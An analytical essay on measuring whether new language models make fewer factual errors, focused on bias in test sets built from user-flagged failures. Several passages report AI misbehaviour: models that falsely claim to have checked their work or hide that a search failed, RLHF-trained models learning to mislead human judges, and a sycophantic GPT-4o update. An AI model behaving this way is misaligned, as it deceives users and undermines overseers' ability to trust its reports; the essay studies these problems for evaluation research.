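Evidence on whether two models share weaknesses is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That's close to the assumption of unrelated weaknesses, although Llama may have got more of these questions wrong in other ways. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for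 more accurate models. A developer's old and new models probably share many weaknesses, so 45% is likely too high for them even if the Beta(1, 9) curve is right.

Still, even closely related models can fail on different prompts. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that fine-tuning the same kind of model with a different random seed can change which linguistic tests it passes. If a developer retrained the source model, changing only the seed, the new model might do better on some of the old failures and fail on other prompts that aren't in the flagged set.

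### Earlier experience with test sets built from failures

Researchers encountered this problem well before developers published results on user flags. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples to fool a language model that judged how one sentence related to another. The test set contained only examples that the model got wrong and other people had verified.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) later tested a range of models on this data in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. On the second and third rounds, most models scored about as well as random guessing, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had been trying to fool, scored markedly worse. A program that picked answers at random would have beaten RoBERTa-Large on those rounds, but that would not show that the program was any good at the task.

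Phang and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with 18 models and four existing datasets. They used one model at a time to filter out easy examples, then ranked all 18 on the rest. Each model dropped several places when it had done the filtering, except for the weakest models, which were already near the bottom, and none rose. They had trained the filtering and tested versions of each model separately from the same base model, so filtering with one version lowered the rank of the other. Even when they left out the tested version of the filtering model, the ranking changed depending on which model did the filtering.

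Filtering with stronger models also left more examples on which human annotators disagreed. When a good model fails, the question or its answer key may be wrong. Reviewers found such errors in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting them raised eight models' accuracy on the affected items by 30 to 40 percentage points. Flagged sets similarly contain mistaken complaints, so flags on the strongest source models' responses may need the most careful checking.

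Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a new model can top a benchmark built from an older model's errors by making fewer errors or "by simply producing different errors". The benchmark has no examples that would catch the different errors. They worried that this would encourage researchers to build models that are different without being better.

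(These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on size.)

OpenAI acknowledges the handicap in another part of the GPT-6 Astra card, which covers resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get harmful help out of a model. On one set of biological prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI calls the older models' low scores "expected" because the attacks were designed to work on past GPT models. The card's section on user-flagged cases has no such warning about the older model.

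### Making the comparison fairer

The simplest precaution is to rerun the source model rather than count its flagged answers as a 100% error rate. One rerun per prompt is enough for a rough average over a large set, but several reruns show which errors persist. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled each prompt 100 times per setting and found that shallow testing substantially understated the risk of failure.

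Rerunning removes the spurious 82% reduction in errors from the example, but the spurious 45% reduction remains because the prompts are harder for the source model. A curator can widen this gap by keeping only errors that the source model repeats. After a second failure, the distribution of the source model's error rate is Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 25%, and the equally good model appears to make 60% fewer errors.

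A better remedy is to pool flags from both models. Suppose the old and new models are equally good and have unrelated weaknesses, and users flag 500 prompts for each.

| | Old model's flagged prompts | New model's flagged prompts | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's error rate | 18% | 10% | 14% |
| New model's error rate | 10% | 18% | 14% |

Each model has to answer the cases flagged for the other model as well as its own. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) explains that testing each model only on its own mistakes is risky because larger models make rarer and harder ones, so the study created the same artificial mistakes for every model.

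A new model has no user flags before release, but a developer could collect some from early testers or repeat the comparison a month after launch. Even then, pooling the two models' flagged cases is fair only if users notice each model's errors about equally often. If the new model's mistakes are more plausible, its half of the set will leave out more of them.

Builders of professional benchmarks sometimes use models from several companies to select tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) selected its hardest groups of tasks by the average score of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This spreads the handicap from selection among the three, but a fourth company's model could still have an advantage over all of them.

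The developer can also compare two models using flags from a third, for instance by using complaints about GPT-5.2 to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6. The older of the two may still resemble the source model more closely. If the two models are equally good, but the older model's chances of error have a correlation of 0.5 with the source model's and the newer model's have none, the older model errs on 14% of the prompts and the newer one on 10%. The newer model then appears to make 29% fewer errors. Prompts chosen without reference to any model's failures, like those in OpenAI's representative set, avoid this problem.

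Developers can check for this kind of bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared 15 models from the families that had helped filter its questions with three models from other families, to check whether the filtering had favoured the families involved. Developers can also measure how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran each model five times on every question and compared every run of one model with every run of the other, giving 25 pairs per question. Doing this for the old and new models on random prompts would show how far to trust the assumption that their weaknesses are unrelated.

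Once the set is reasonably fair, a *paired test* makes the comparison more precise because both models answered the same prompts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, the old model errs on 400 and the new one on 360. Treated as two separate samples, these results differ by 4 percentage points with a margin of error of 4.3, so chance could explain the difference. But suppose both models err on 300 of the prompts, only the old one errs on 100, and only the new one errs on 60. The shared failures don't show which model is better, so the test uses only the 160 prompts on which exactly one model errs. A split of 100 to 60 would be unlikely if the models were equally good on these prompts, and the margin of error on the 4-point difference falls to 2.5 points.

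Pairing helps most when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. OpenAI tried paired intervals when it compared simulated with real traffic for the GPT-5.6 card and found they made little difference. Pairing also does not remove bias, and a precise estimate from a biased set could mislead more than an imprecise one.

### False claims and answers with errors

OpenAI's results also depend on whether it counts claims or answers. When it announced GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full answers were 18% less likely to contain any error.

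Both figures can be right even if the two models make the same number of claims. An answer with n independent claims, each false with probability p, contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose GPT-5.2 made 20 claims per answer and 8% were false. Then 81.1% of its answers contained an error. Cutting the false claims by a third, to 5.36%, leaves 66.8% of answers with an error, a reduction of only 18%. The reduction is smaller than a third because many answers contained several false claims, and removing one of them doesn't make the answer correct.

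The gap nearly disappears when errors are rare. If only 0.5% of claims had originally been false, the same cut would have reduced the share of answers with an error by 32%. The two measures can therefore change by different amounts on a flagged set but by similar amounts in ordinary use.

OpenAI reported a larger gap for GPT-5.5, writing that the model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's and that its answers contained an error 3% less often. OpenAI probably meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, which matches how it described GPT-5.4. The literal reading is possible only if at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims were false, because a 23% increase from any higher accuracy would exceed 100%.

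On that reading, OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer works well. The rates and claim counts in this table are invented to fit the reported changes.

| | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with an error | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5, if it made no more claims | 20 | 3.85% | 54.4% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5, with a quarter more claims | 25 | 3.85% | 62.5% | 0.96 |

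With 20 claims, the share of answers with an error would have fallen by 15%. With 25, it falls by 2.5%, close to the reported 3%. (Real errors probably cluster, because a model that misunderstands a question may get several claims wrong at once, so the true numbers could be quite different.)

The last column is the most useful for someone who reads the whole answer. In this example, each answer from GPT-5.5 contains almost as many false claims as before, but more true ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the reader wanted the extra claims. A model could halve its claim-level error rate by adding ten obvious facts to an answer with ten claims, without correcting anything. Conversely, it could lower its response-level rate by saying less.

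Publishing the number of claims per answer would let readers see which of these had happened. OpenAI has run several models at different levels of verbosity to see how length affects its health scores, and it now adjusts the scores for length. It could do something similar for factual errors.

### Repeating the flagged error

The GPT-6 Astra card reports two measures, whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged error. If the flagged error was a composer's birthplace, a new model avoids repeating it by giving the correct town, but also by leaving the birthplace out, refusing to answer, or naming a different wrong town. A different wrong town still counts as an error on the first measure.

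Regression to the mean affects the second measure, how often a model repeats the flagged error, more than the first, how often its answers contain any error. Suppose a biography contains 15 claims, and the source model's chance of error on each claim independently follows the Beta(1, 9) curve. The user flags one claim. When the source model answers again, it has an 18% chance of getting that claim wrong and a 10% chance of getting each of the other 14 wrong, so 81.3% of its answers contain an error. An equally good, unrelated model has a 10% chance of error on each of the 15 claims, so 79.4% of its answers contain an error, about 2% fewer than for the source model. But it repeats the flagged error at least 45% less often, and the gap widens if it sometimes gets that claim wrong in a different way.

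The July card's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 roughly follows this pattern. Selection could have produced part of the result if some of the flagged cases came from GPT-5.5. OpenAI says only that the flags concerned "prior models", so what it published is just as consistent with a real improvement on known faults.

Astra's results are harder to explain this way, because OpenAI reports substantially fewer errors of any kind as well as fewer repeats of the flagged errors. If none of the flagged cases came from the comparison model, GPT-5.6 Sol, most of Sol's disadvantage from selection disappears. If some did, selection could still affect both measures, since a prompt that led Sol to make one wrong claim may be on a subject where Sol gets many things wrong. OpenAI adds that the improvements are largest at very low latency and reasoning settings, so users who give the model longer to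 think may see a smaller difference.

### Training on the flags

A developer who collects complaints will want to train on them. That may help users, but it also makes the flagged set easier for the new model. Suppose a model errs on 40% of 1,000 flagged prompts, and the developer trains its successor on corrected answers to 300 of them. This cuts the error rate on those 300 to 10% and changes nothing else. The error rate on the full flagged set falls to 31%, an apparent relative improvement of 22.5%. The test for repeated errors is especially vulnerable to this effect, because one learned correction is enough to pass it.

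OpenAI lists information that users provide among GPT-5.5's training data, but doesn't say whether this includes flagged conversations or how it keeps test prompts out. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card notes that two tests of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs shared some data with training, so they didn't show how the model would handle new attacks. For Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker model that had played no part in creating the training data. The equivalent for flags would be to set aside all complaints from some users, or from some period, before training begins.

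Removing the contaminated prompts afterwards is less reliable. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) tested a detector that missed about 14% of the leaked questions and wrongly discarded 10% of the clean ones. When much of the test had leaked, scores stayed substantially inflated after filtering. A developer has its own training records, so it should do better than an outside detector. But a corrected answer may also reach the model indirectly, for example through a reward model trained on the same thumbs-downs.

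### Prompts that go out of date

A new model can also score higher on old flagged prompts because its training data is more recent. Suppose users in March flag wrong answers about an election held in February, which the source model's training data doesn't cover. By September, a new model has been trained on data that includes the result, and it answers all these prompts correctly. But users in September are asking about an election held in August, which the new model may also get wrong. It has improved on the flagged set, but it might be no better on current events than the source model was in March.

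The correct answer can change too. If a user flags an answer for naming the wrong head of a company, and that person later gets the job, a new model that names the same person is right even though it repeats the flagged answer. The grader therefore has to know whether to judge the answer as of the date of the flag or as of today.

Testing the two models at different times also makes their scores harder to compare if they can search the web. OpenAI says that in a separate test of web research, it tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2, and the scores reflect changes in its search system and the internet as well as in the model. Running both models on the same day with the same search tool avoids this problem.

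Old prompts also reflect what people thought a chatbot could do. Bowman and Dahl make the same point about questions collected from any real product. For example, users who didn't trust the source model with their tax returns couldn't flag its mistakes on them. If they give that job to its successor, the old flags won't include the errors that result.

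## Whether gains carry over to errors users never notice

Suppose a new model does better on flagged prompts, even after the developer allows for the source model's disadvantage. Those prompts are in the set because somebody noticed an error. Whether the new model also makes fewer errors that nobody notices depends on why the source model went wrong and what the developer changed.

### When the two kinds of error share a cause

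Gains should largely carry over when missing knowledge causes both the errors users flag and the ones they never notice, as with the composer's birthplace and premiere dates. Training the model on more music history should reduce both kinds of error.

Web search should help in much the same way, since a model that looks up the composer will often find both facts on one page. It won't help with a contract clause that appears only in the user's own file.

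Many wrong answers are guesses. A model that lacks information about when a treaty took effect can output "I don't know" or a plausible date. Training it to output "I don't know" in such cases should remove wrong guesses whether or not users would have caught them. The benefit may even be larger for unnoticed errors, because people mostly ask for dates they don't know.

Gains are much less likely to carry over when a fix targets what users see. Say users complain about dead links, so the developer adds a program that tests every link and deletes the ones that don't load. The complaints stop, but if the model invented a court case along with a link to it, the case is still in the answer, and the reader has lost the easiest clue that it doesn't exist.

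Running code before showing it to the user is a better fix, but it also helps with only one kind of error. It catches a program that crashes, but not one that adds up the wrong column without crashing.

### What a fall in flags could mean

In the earlier example of a million answers, users flag 300 of the model's 10,000 noticeable errors and 100 of its 40,000 hidden ones. The table shows four ways a new model could differ, assuming users flag each kind of error at the same rate as before.

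| What changes in the new model | Flags | Fall in flags | Errors | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the noticeable errors disappear | 250 | 37.5% | 45,000 | 10% |
| Half of the hidden errors disappear | 350 | 12.5% | 30,000 | 40% |
| Half of both disappear | 200 | 50% | 25,000 | 50% |
| Half of the noticeable errors become hidden | about 263 | 34% | 50,000 | 0% |

A developer who counts only flags would struggle to tell the first row from the last and would think the second row was the least successful of the four.

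The same fall in flags can also accompany a much larger fall in errors. If the new model made no hidden errors and a sixth fewer noticeable ones, flags would fall by 37.5%, but total errors would fall by 83%. So as long as hidden errors don't increase, a 37.5% fall in flags is compatible with any fall in total errors from 10% to 83%.

Testing the new model on the 400 flagged prompts gives the developer more information, especially if it has labelled each flagged error by how noticeable it is. In the first row, the developer could see that the new model still makes all 100 hidden errors. It would still know nothing about the kinds of error that users never flagged.

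### OpenAI's three prompt sets

OpenAI has twice published results that allow a rough test of carry-over. It ran ChatGPT's everyday models on three prompt sets, only one of which was selected using user complaints. The table shows how far factual errors fell compared with the previous model. The two exact figures, which refer to false claims, are OpenAI's, as reported by The Verge (2026). The others come from OpenAI's May and August cards.

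| New model | Previous model | Factuality-heavy prompts | User-flagged prompts | High-stakes prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | "Significant" | 37.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 30% | About 30% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% | About 60% | About 60% |

The model also improved on prompts that weren't chosen because of user complaints. The factuality-heavy prompts are the most useful evidence of this, because they represent ordinary fact-heavy conversations and the grader also counts errors that users don't notice.

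Sol's 60% is too large to come from noticeable errors alone, unless users notice most errors. If a fifth of the previous model's errors were noticeable, as in the example, then removing every one of them would have cut the total by only 20%. The other 40 percentage points would have to come from hidden errors. In general, if a share s of the old errors were noticeable and the total fell by a share f, hidden errors fell by at least

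(f − s) ÷ (1 − s).

With s at 20%, the minimum fall in hidden errors is half for Sol but only an eighth for Luna. If users could notice 40% of errors on these prompts, the minimum would be a third for Sol and zero for Luna. The real falls could be much larger.

The flagged set didn't obviously exaggerate the gains. Flagged prompts put the model that originally failed on them at a disadvantage, which should make improvement look larger there than elsewhere. But in May, the flagged prompts showed a smaller gain than the high-stakes ones, and in August they showed about the same gain as the factuality-heavy ones. Perhaps few of the flags came from the models OpenAI used for comparison, or the real gain on flagged prompts was smaller and selection inflated it.

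Luna's uneven results fit the idea that carry-over depends on the cause. Luna is a small model, so it may not know many more facts than its predecessor did. A small model can still learn to be careful with medical, legal and financial questions, and that might cut errors on the high-stakes set without doing as much for questions about composers. Sol's even improvement looks more like the result of better knowledge or less guessing in general. (OpenAI hasn't said what caused either pattern.)

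The high-stakes result is encouraging because users would probably miss many of the errors on those prompts. Patients and tenants can rarely check what a chatbot tells them about medicine or law. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of the prompts came from professionals, who would catch more errors.

Part of the August improvement could come from shorter answers, which have less room for errors. OpenAI's card doesn't include answer lengths for the three prompt sets, but it does for HealthBench, a test of health conversations, where Sol's answers were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's and Luna's were 18% shorter. If answers to factual questions shrank as much and each claim was as likely to be false as before, the number of false claims per answer would fall by about a fifth. That is far less than 60%, but it would be a large part of Luna's 30% if OpenAI was counting answers with errors rather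 than false claims. OpenAI doesn't say in its summary which it counted.

Small differences between the columns may be noise. When OpenAI revised the internal hallucination benchmark in its Astra launch post, Astra's apparent improvement over Sol went from 66% to 79%, then back to 66%. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the setup and the run. When error rates are low, a few points can change the relative improvement a lot. A gap between 30% and 37% might therefore not be real, though the gap between Luna's 30% and 60% probably is.

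All three sets also share a grader. Suppose Sol cut the 50,000 errors in the example by 60%, to 20,000, but another 20,000 errors that the grader can't recognise, such as invented contract clauses, didn't change. The true total would fall from 70,000 to 40,000, or by 43%. The true reduction would be even smaller if the new model had learned to make more errors of the kinds the grader can't recognise, and none of the three sets would reveal that change.

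### When old failures and ordinary traffic disagree

The evidence from GPT-5.5 is less reassuring. Its claims were more accurate than GPT-5.4's on flagged prompts, but it seemed to fabricate facts more often on representative prompts. OpenAI found that some other kinds of deceptive behaviour had become rarer on those representative prompts.

Both results could be right. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer, so a smaller share of its claims could be false even if more users get at least one invented fact. The tests also count different things, because a model can repeat a falsehood from its training data without inventing anything.

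The increase may instead be an artifact of OpenAI's de-identification process, as OpenAI suspects. For example, if a placeholder replaces the name of a user's employer, a model that fills the gap with a plausible company name will seem to have fabricated a fact, though it might have used the right name in the original conversation. Suppose both models really fabricate facts in 1% of answers, but placeholders add 0.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.8 for GPT-5.5. The measured rates would then be 1.5% and 1.8%, an apparent increase of 20%.

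OpenAI has reason to be wary of such results. In the same card, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on a test of hateful content (0.868 compared with 0.943). OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The caveat about fabricated facts is therefore reasonable, but it leaves the question open, because a suspected measurement error isn't evidence that fabrication went down.

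Tests built from old failures can also disagree with live results in the opposite direction. OpenAI's August card includes a test, built around cases that earlier models handled badly, in which simulated users hold long conversations about self-harm. The share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% for Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried Sol with real users, and it is still investigating the difference. Unsafe replies may be too rare in ordinary use for a short trial to detect a change.

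In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, prompts selected for past misbehaviour predicted the direction of change in only 54% of cases, which suggests that gains on such prompts often fail to carry over for disallowed content. The results on the three sets suggest that factual errors may be more consistent across prompts than policy violations, but nobody has published the same comparison for factual errors.

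### Tests that don't wait for a complaint

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests for guessing directly. It asks factual questions with known answers in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

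A rate of 90% means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 90% of the time instead of answering "I don't know." This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate isn't the share of all answers that are false.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model at the time. Its hallucination rate was 86%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining questions, or 37% of all questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%. A model with GPT-5.5's accuracy and Opus 4.7's hallucination rate would have given wrong answers to only 15% of all questions.

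This matters for carry-over because confident guesses are errors that users tend to miss. Artificial Analysis found that the next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but had a higher hallucination rate (*GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost*, 2026). It then found a large drop in that rate from Sol to the following release, GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

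| New model and its predecessor | OpenAI's flagged set | Artificial Analysis's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | Claims less likely to be false, but only 3% fewer answers with an error | More accurate, with a modest improvement in hallucination rate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors, but significantly fewer repeats of the flagged error | Slightly more accurate, with a higher hallucination rate |
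| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors and significantly fewer repeats | 4 points more accurate, with a hallucination rate of 51% instead of 92% |

When OpenAI counts answers with any error, the flagged set roughly agrees with the outside test. Both show small or mixed changes for the first two releases and a big improvement for Astra. The count of repeated errors agrees less well with the outside test. Sol repeated significantly fewer of the errors users had flagged, even though it had become more likely to guess. This is consistent with low carry-over, although the source model's disadvantage could also explain part of it. Three releases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to give more weight to the count of answers with any error than to the count of repeated errors.

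Astra's accuracy also rose on the outside test, so its improvement didn't come only from refusing more questions. If Sol got 58% of the questions right and Astra 62%, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 39% to 19%. When Astra didn't have the right answer, it still guessed about half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since scored 4% on a revised version of the test, but that version drops questions that had become too easy, so the score isn't directly comparable.

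Unlike in ordinary use of ChatGPT, models in the outside test can't search the web, and a wrong answer counts as wrong even if the model says it isn't sure. A model that guesses badly from memory might do well in ChatGPT, where it can look things up. Artificial Analysis also ran Sol and Astra at their maximum reasoning effort, while OpenAI found that Astra's gains on flagged prompts were largest at very low settings.

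Artificial Analysis publishes some of its test questions and keeps others private, which lets it check whether gains carry over within the test. Across 86 models, scores on the two groups had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so developers don't seem to have tuned their models to the public questions. A developer could make the same comparison between user-flagged failures its staff worked with and ones they had never seen.

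OpenAI's own tests of Astra cover errors that users could rarely detect. In one, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and OpenAI checks whether the final message mentions this. A user who gets a fluent answer can't tell that the search never happened. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. In another test, on coding tasks, Sol made misleading statements about its work, such as claiming to have checked something when it hadn't, four times as often as Astra.

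These results are the best sign that Astra's improvement goes beyond what users complain about. But they come from tasks that OpenAI designed to provoke particular kinds of dishonesty, so a model could do well on them and still get the premiere date wrong.

### When developers train on approval

Users affect how the developer measures errors. Their ratings can also affect the model itself if the developer trains it to give answers that people rate highly.

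Suppose a user asks when a treaty took effect and sees two answers. One is that the sources disagree, and the other is a wrong year, stated confidently. A user who doesn't know the year may well give the confident answer a thumbs-up. Training on many such ratings would reward confidence, and the model could learn to sound right without being right more often.

In the example of a million answers, this kind of training might halve the rate at which users notice errors, from 60% to 30% for noticeable ones and from 5% to 2.5% for hidden ones. Flags would fall from 400 to 200 even though the model would still make 50,000 errors. Someone counting flags could not distinguish this from a model that makes half as many errors of both kinds.

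On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

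OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

Flattery isn't the same as factual error, so the episode doesn't show that the update made false claims harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that addressed this more directly. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are predicted to approve of. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers to questions about long reading passages and their solutions to programming problems were correct.

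After the training, people approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming ones. On the reading questions, the models had learned to argue more persuasively for wrong answers. In programming, they made fewer of the common mistakes that people check for, and some of their faulty programs passed the tests the participants wrote.

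That last result closely resembles a fix that targets what users see, because the models learned to avoid the visible mistakes and kept the others. However, the models were small even by 2024 standards, and the participants were judging answers to someone else's questions under a time limit. Users with more time and a real bug of their own may be harder to fool. Developers also use other training signals alongside approval, such as whether code passes hidden tests, which should reduce the reward for misleading answers.

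A flagged set offers some protection against mistaking a more convincing model for a more accurate one, because a grader, not the user, checks the new answers. If a new model is more convincing but no more accurate, its error rate on existing flagged prompts should stay about the same, unless its answers also convince the grader. But if the developer builds the next set from complaints about the new model, that set will mostly lack the errors that its more convincing answers hide from users.

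### The case for listening to complaints anyway

User feedback sometimes counts against flattery. The April 2025 update had passed OpenAI's own tests, but users soon recognised the model as a problem and complained loudly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

The trial may have missed the sycophancy because a single flattering reply is pleasant. Flattery becomes irritating or worrying when the model praises every idea, or when people compare notes and find it has called them all brilliant. Users often complain after they have seen this pattern, whereas a thumbs-up records their first reaction. Complaints can also reveal false confidence after the fact. Someone who missed a flight because they relied on a confident answer is likely to complain and to be specific about what the model got wrong.

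Confirmed complaints are also a safer training signal than approval. If a user says a birthplace is wrong and a checker finds the correct town, the developer can train the model on the correct town without rewarding a more persuasive wrong answer. The training still concentrates on errors that somebody noticed, though that alone wouldn't make the hidden errors worse. In the example, a noticeable error is twelve times as likely as a hidden one to lead to a correction.

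People complain about flattery or false confidence only once they notice it. A missed flight makes an error obvious, but a wrong date in a school essay will probably never be noticed. Complaints are therefore useful for catching a model that flatters everyone, but much less useful for catching one that is wrong in ways its users find convincing.

### An experiment that would measure carry-over

A developer could measure carry-over directly by having experts check both models' answers to ordinary prompts, then testing which of the errors people notice. It would work like this:

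1. The developer draws prompts at random from recent traffic, whether or not anyone complained. Both models answer all of them on the same day, with the same tools and with any files the user supplied.
2. Experts in each subject list the errors in every answer. They don't know which model wrote it.
3. The developer shows each faulty answer to about 20 people who resemble the original user, mixed with correct answers and without saying which are which. Someone counts as noticing an error only if they can say what it is.
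4. The developer sorts the errors by how many people noticed them, and compares the two models within each group.
5. It runs both models on the flagged set and compares the fall in errors there with the fall in each group.

If errors fell by 40% on the flagged set and errors that almost nobody noticed fell by 30%, three quarters of the gain would have carried over.

The third step includes correct answers because people also object to true statements, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Simply counting disagreements would greatly overstate how many errors they noticed.

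The developer has to run the third step on both models' errors, because training may change how convincing the errors are. If it measured notice rates only for the old model and assumed that wrong dates are always equally hard to spot, it would not find out whether training had made errors harder to notice.

With 20 people per error, errors can only be sorted into broad groups by how often people notice them. If one person in 20 notices an error, the true notice rate could be from about 0.1% to 25%. Twenty people are enough to separate errors that most people catch from those that few do, but not to separate a notice rate of 5% from one of zero.

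Hidden errors would be easier to compare between models than noticeable ones, because there are more of them. Suppose, as in the example, 4% of the old model's answers contain a hidden error and 1% contain a noticeable one. Suppose also that the new model halves both rates.

| Random prompts | Fall in hidden errors | Fall in noticeable errors | Expert hours at 15 minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
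| 1,000 | 2 points, plus or minus 1.5 | 0.5 points, plus or minus 0.8 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 2 points, plus or minus 0.7 | 0.5 points, plus or minus 0.3 | 2,500 |

These margins treat the two models' results as separate samples, so a paired test could narrow them somewhat.

Five hundred expert hours would be enough to tell whether hidden errors had roughly halved or stayed the same. A 10% fall, from 4% to 3.6%, would be much harder to detect. The developer would need about 17,500 prompts and nearly 9,000 hours just to bring the margin of error down to the size of the change. It could save much of that time by having experts check only a sample of an automatic grader's verdicts.

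One comparison would apply only to that pair of models. Sol and Luna came out on the same day and improved in quite different ways, so a developer would need results from several releases to learn how far it can rely on the flagged set. OpenAI already tracks something similar for its health tests. In the Astra card, it reports that improvements on HealthBench Professional, its test for clinicians' use, have predicted gains on other held-out evaluations much better than improvements on the older versions of HealthBench. OpenAI could publish the same kind of record for flagged prompts, showing how well improvements on them predict the results of expert audits.
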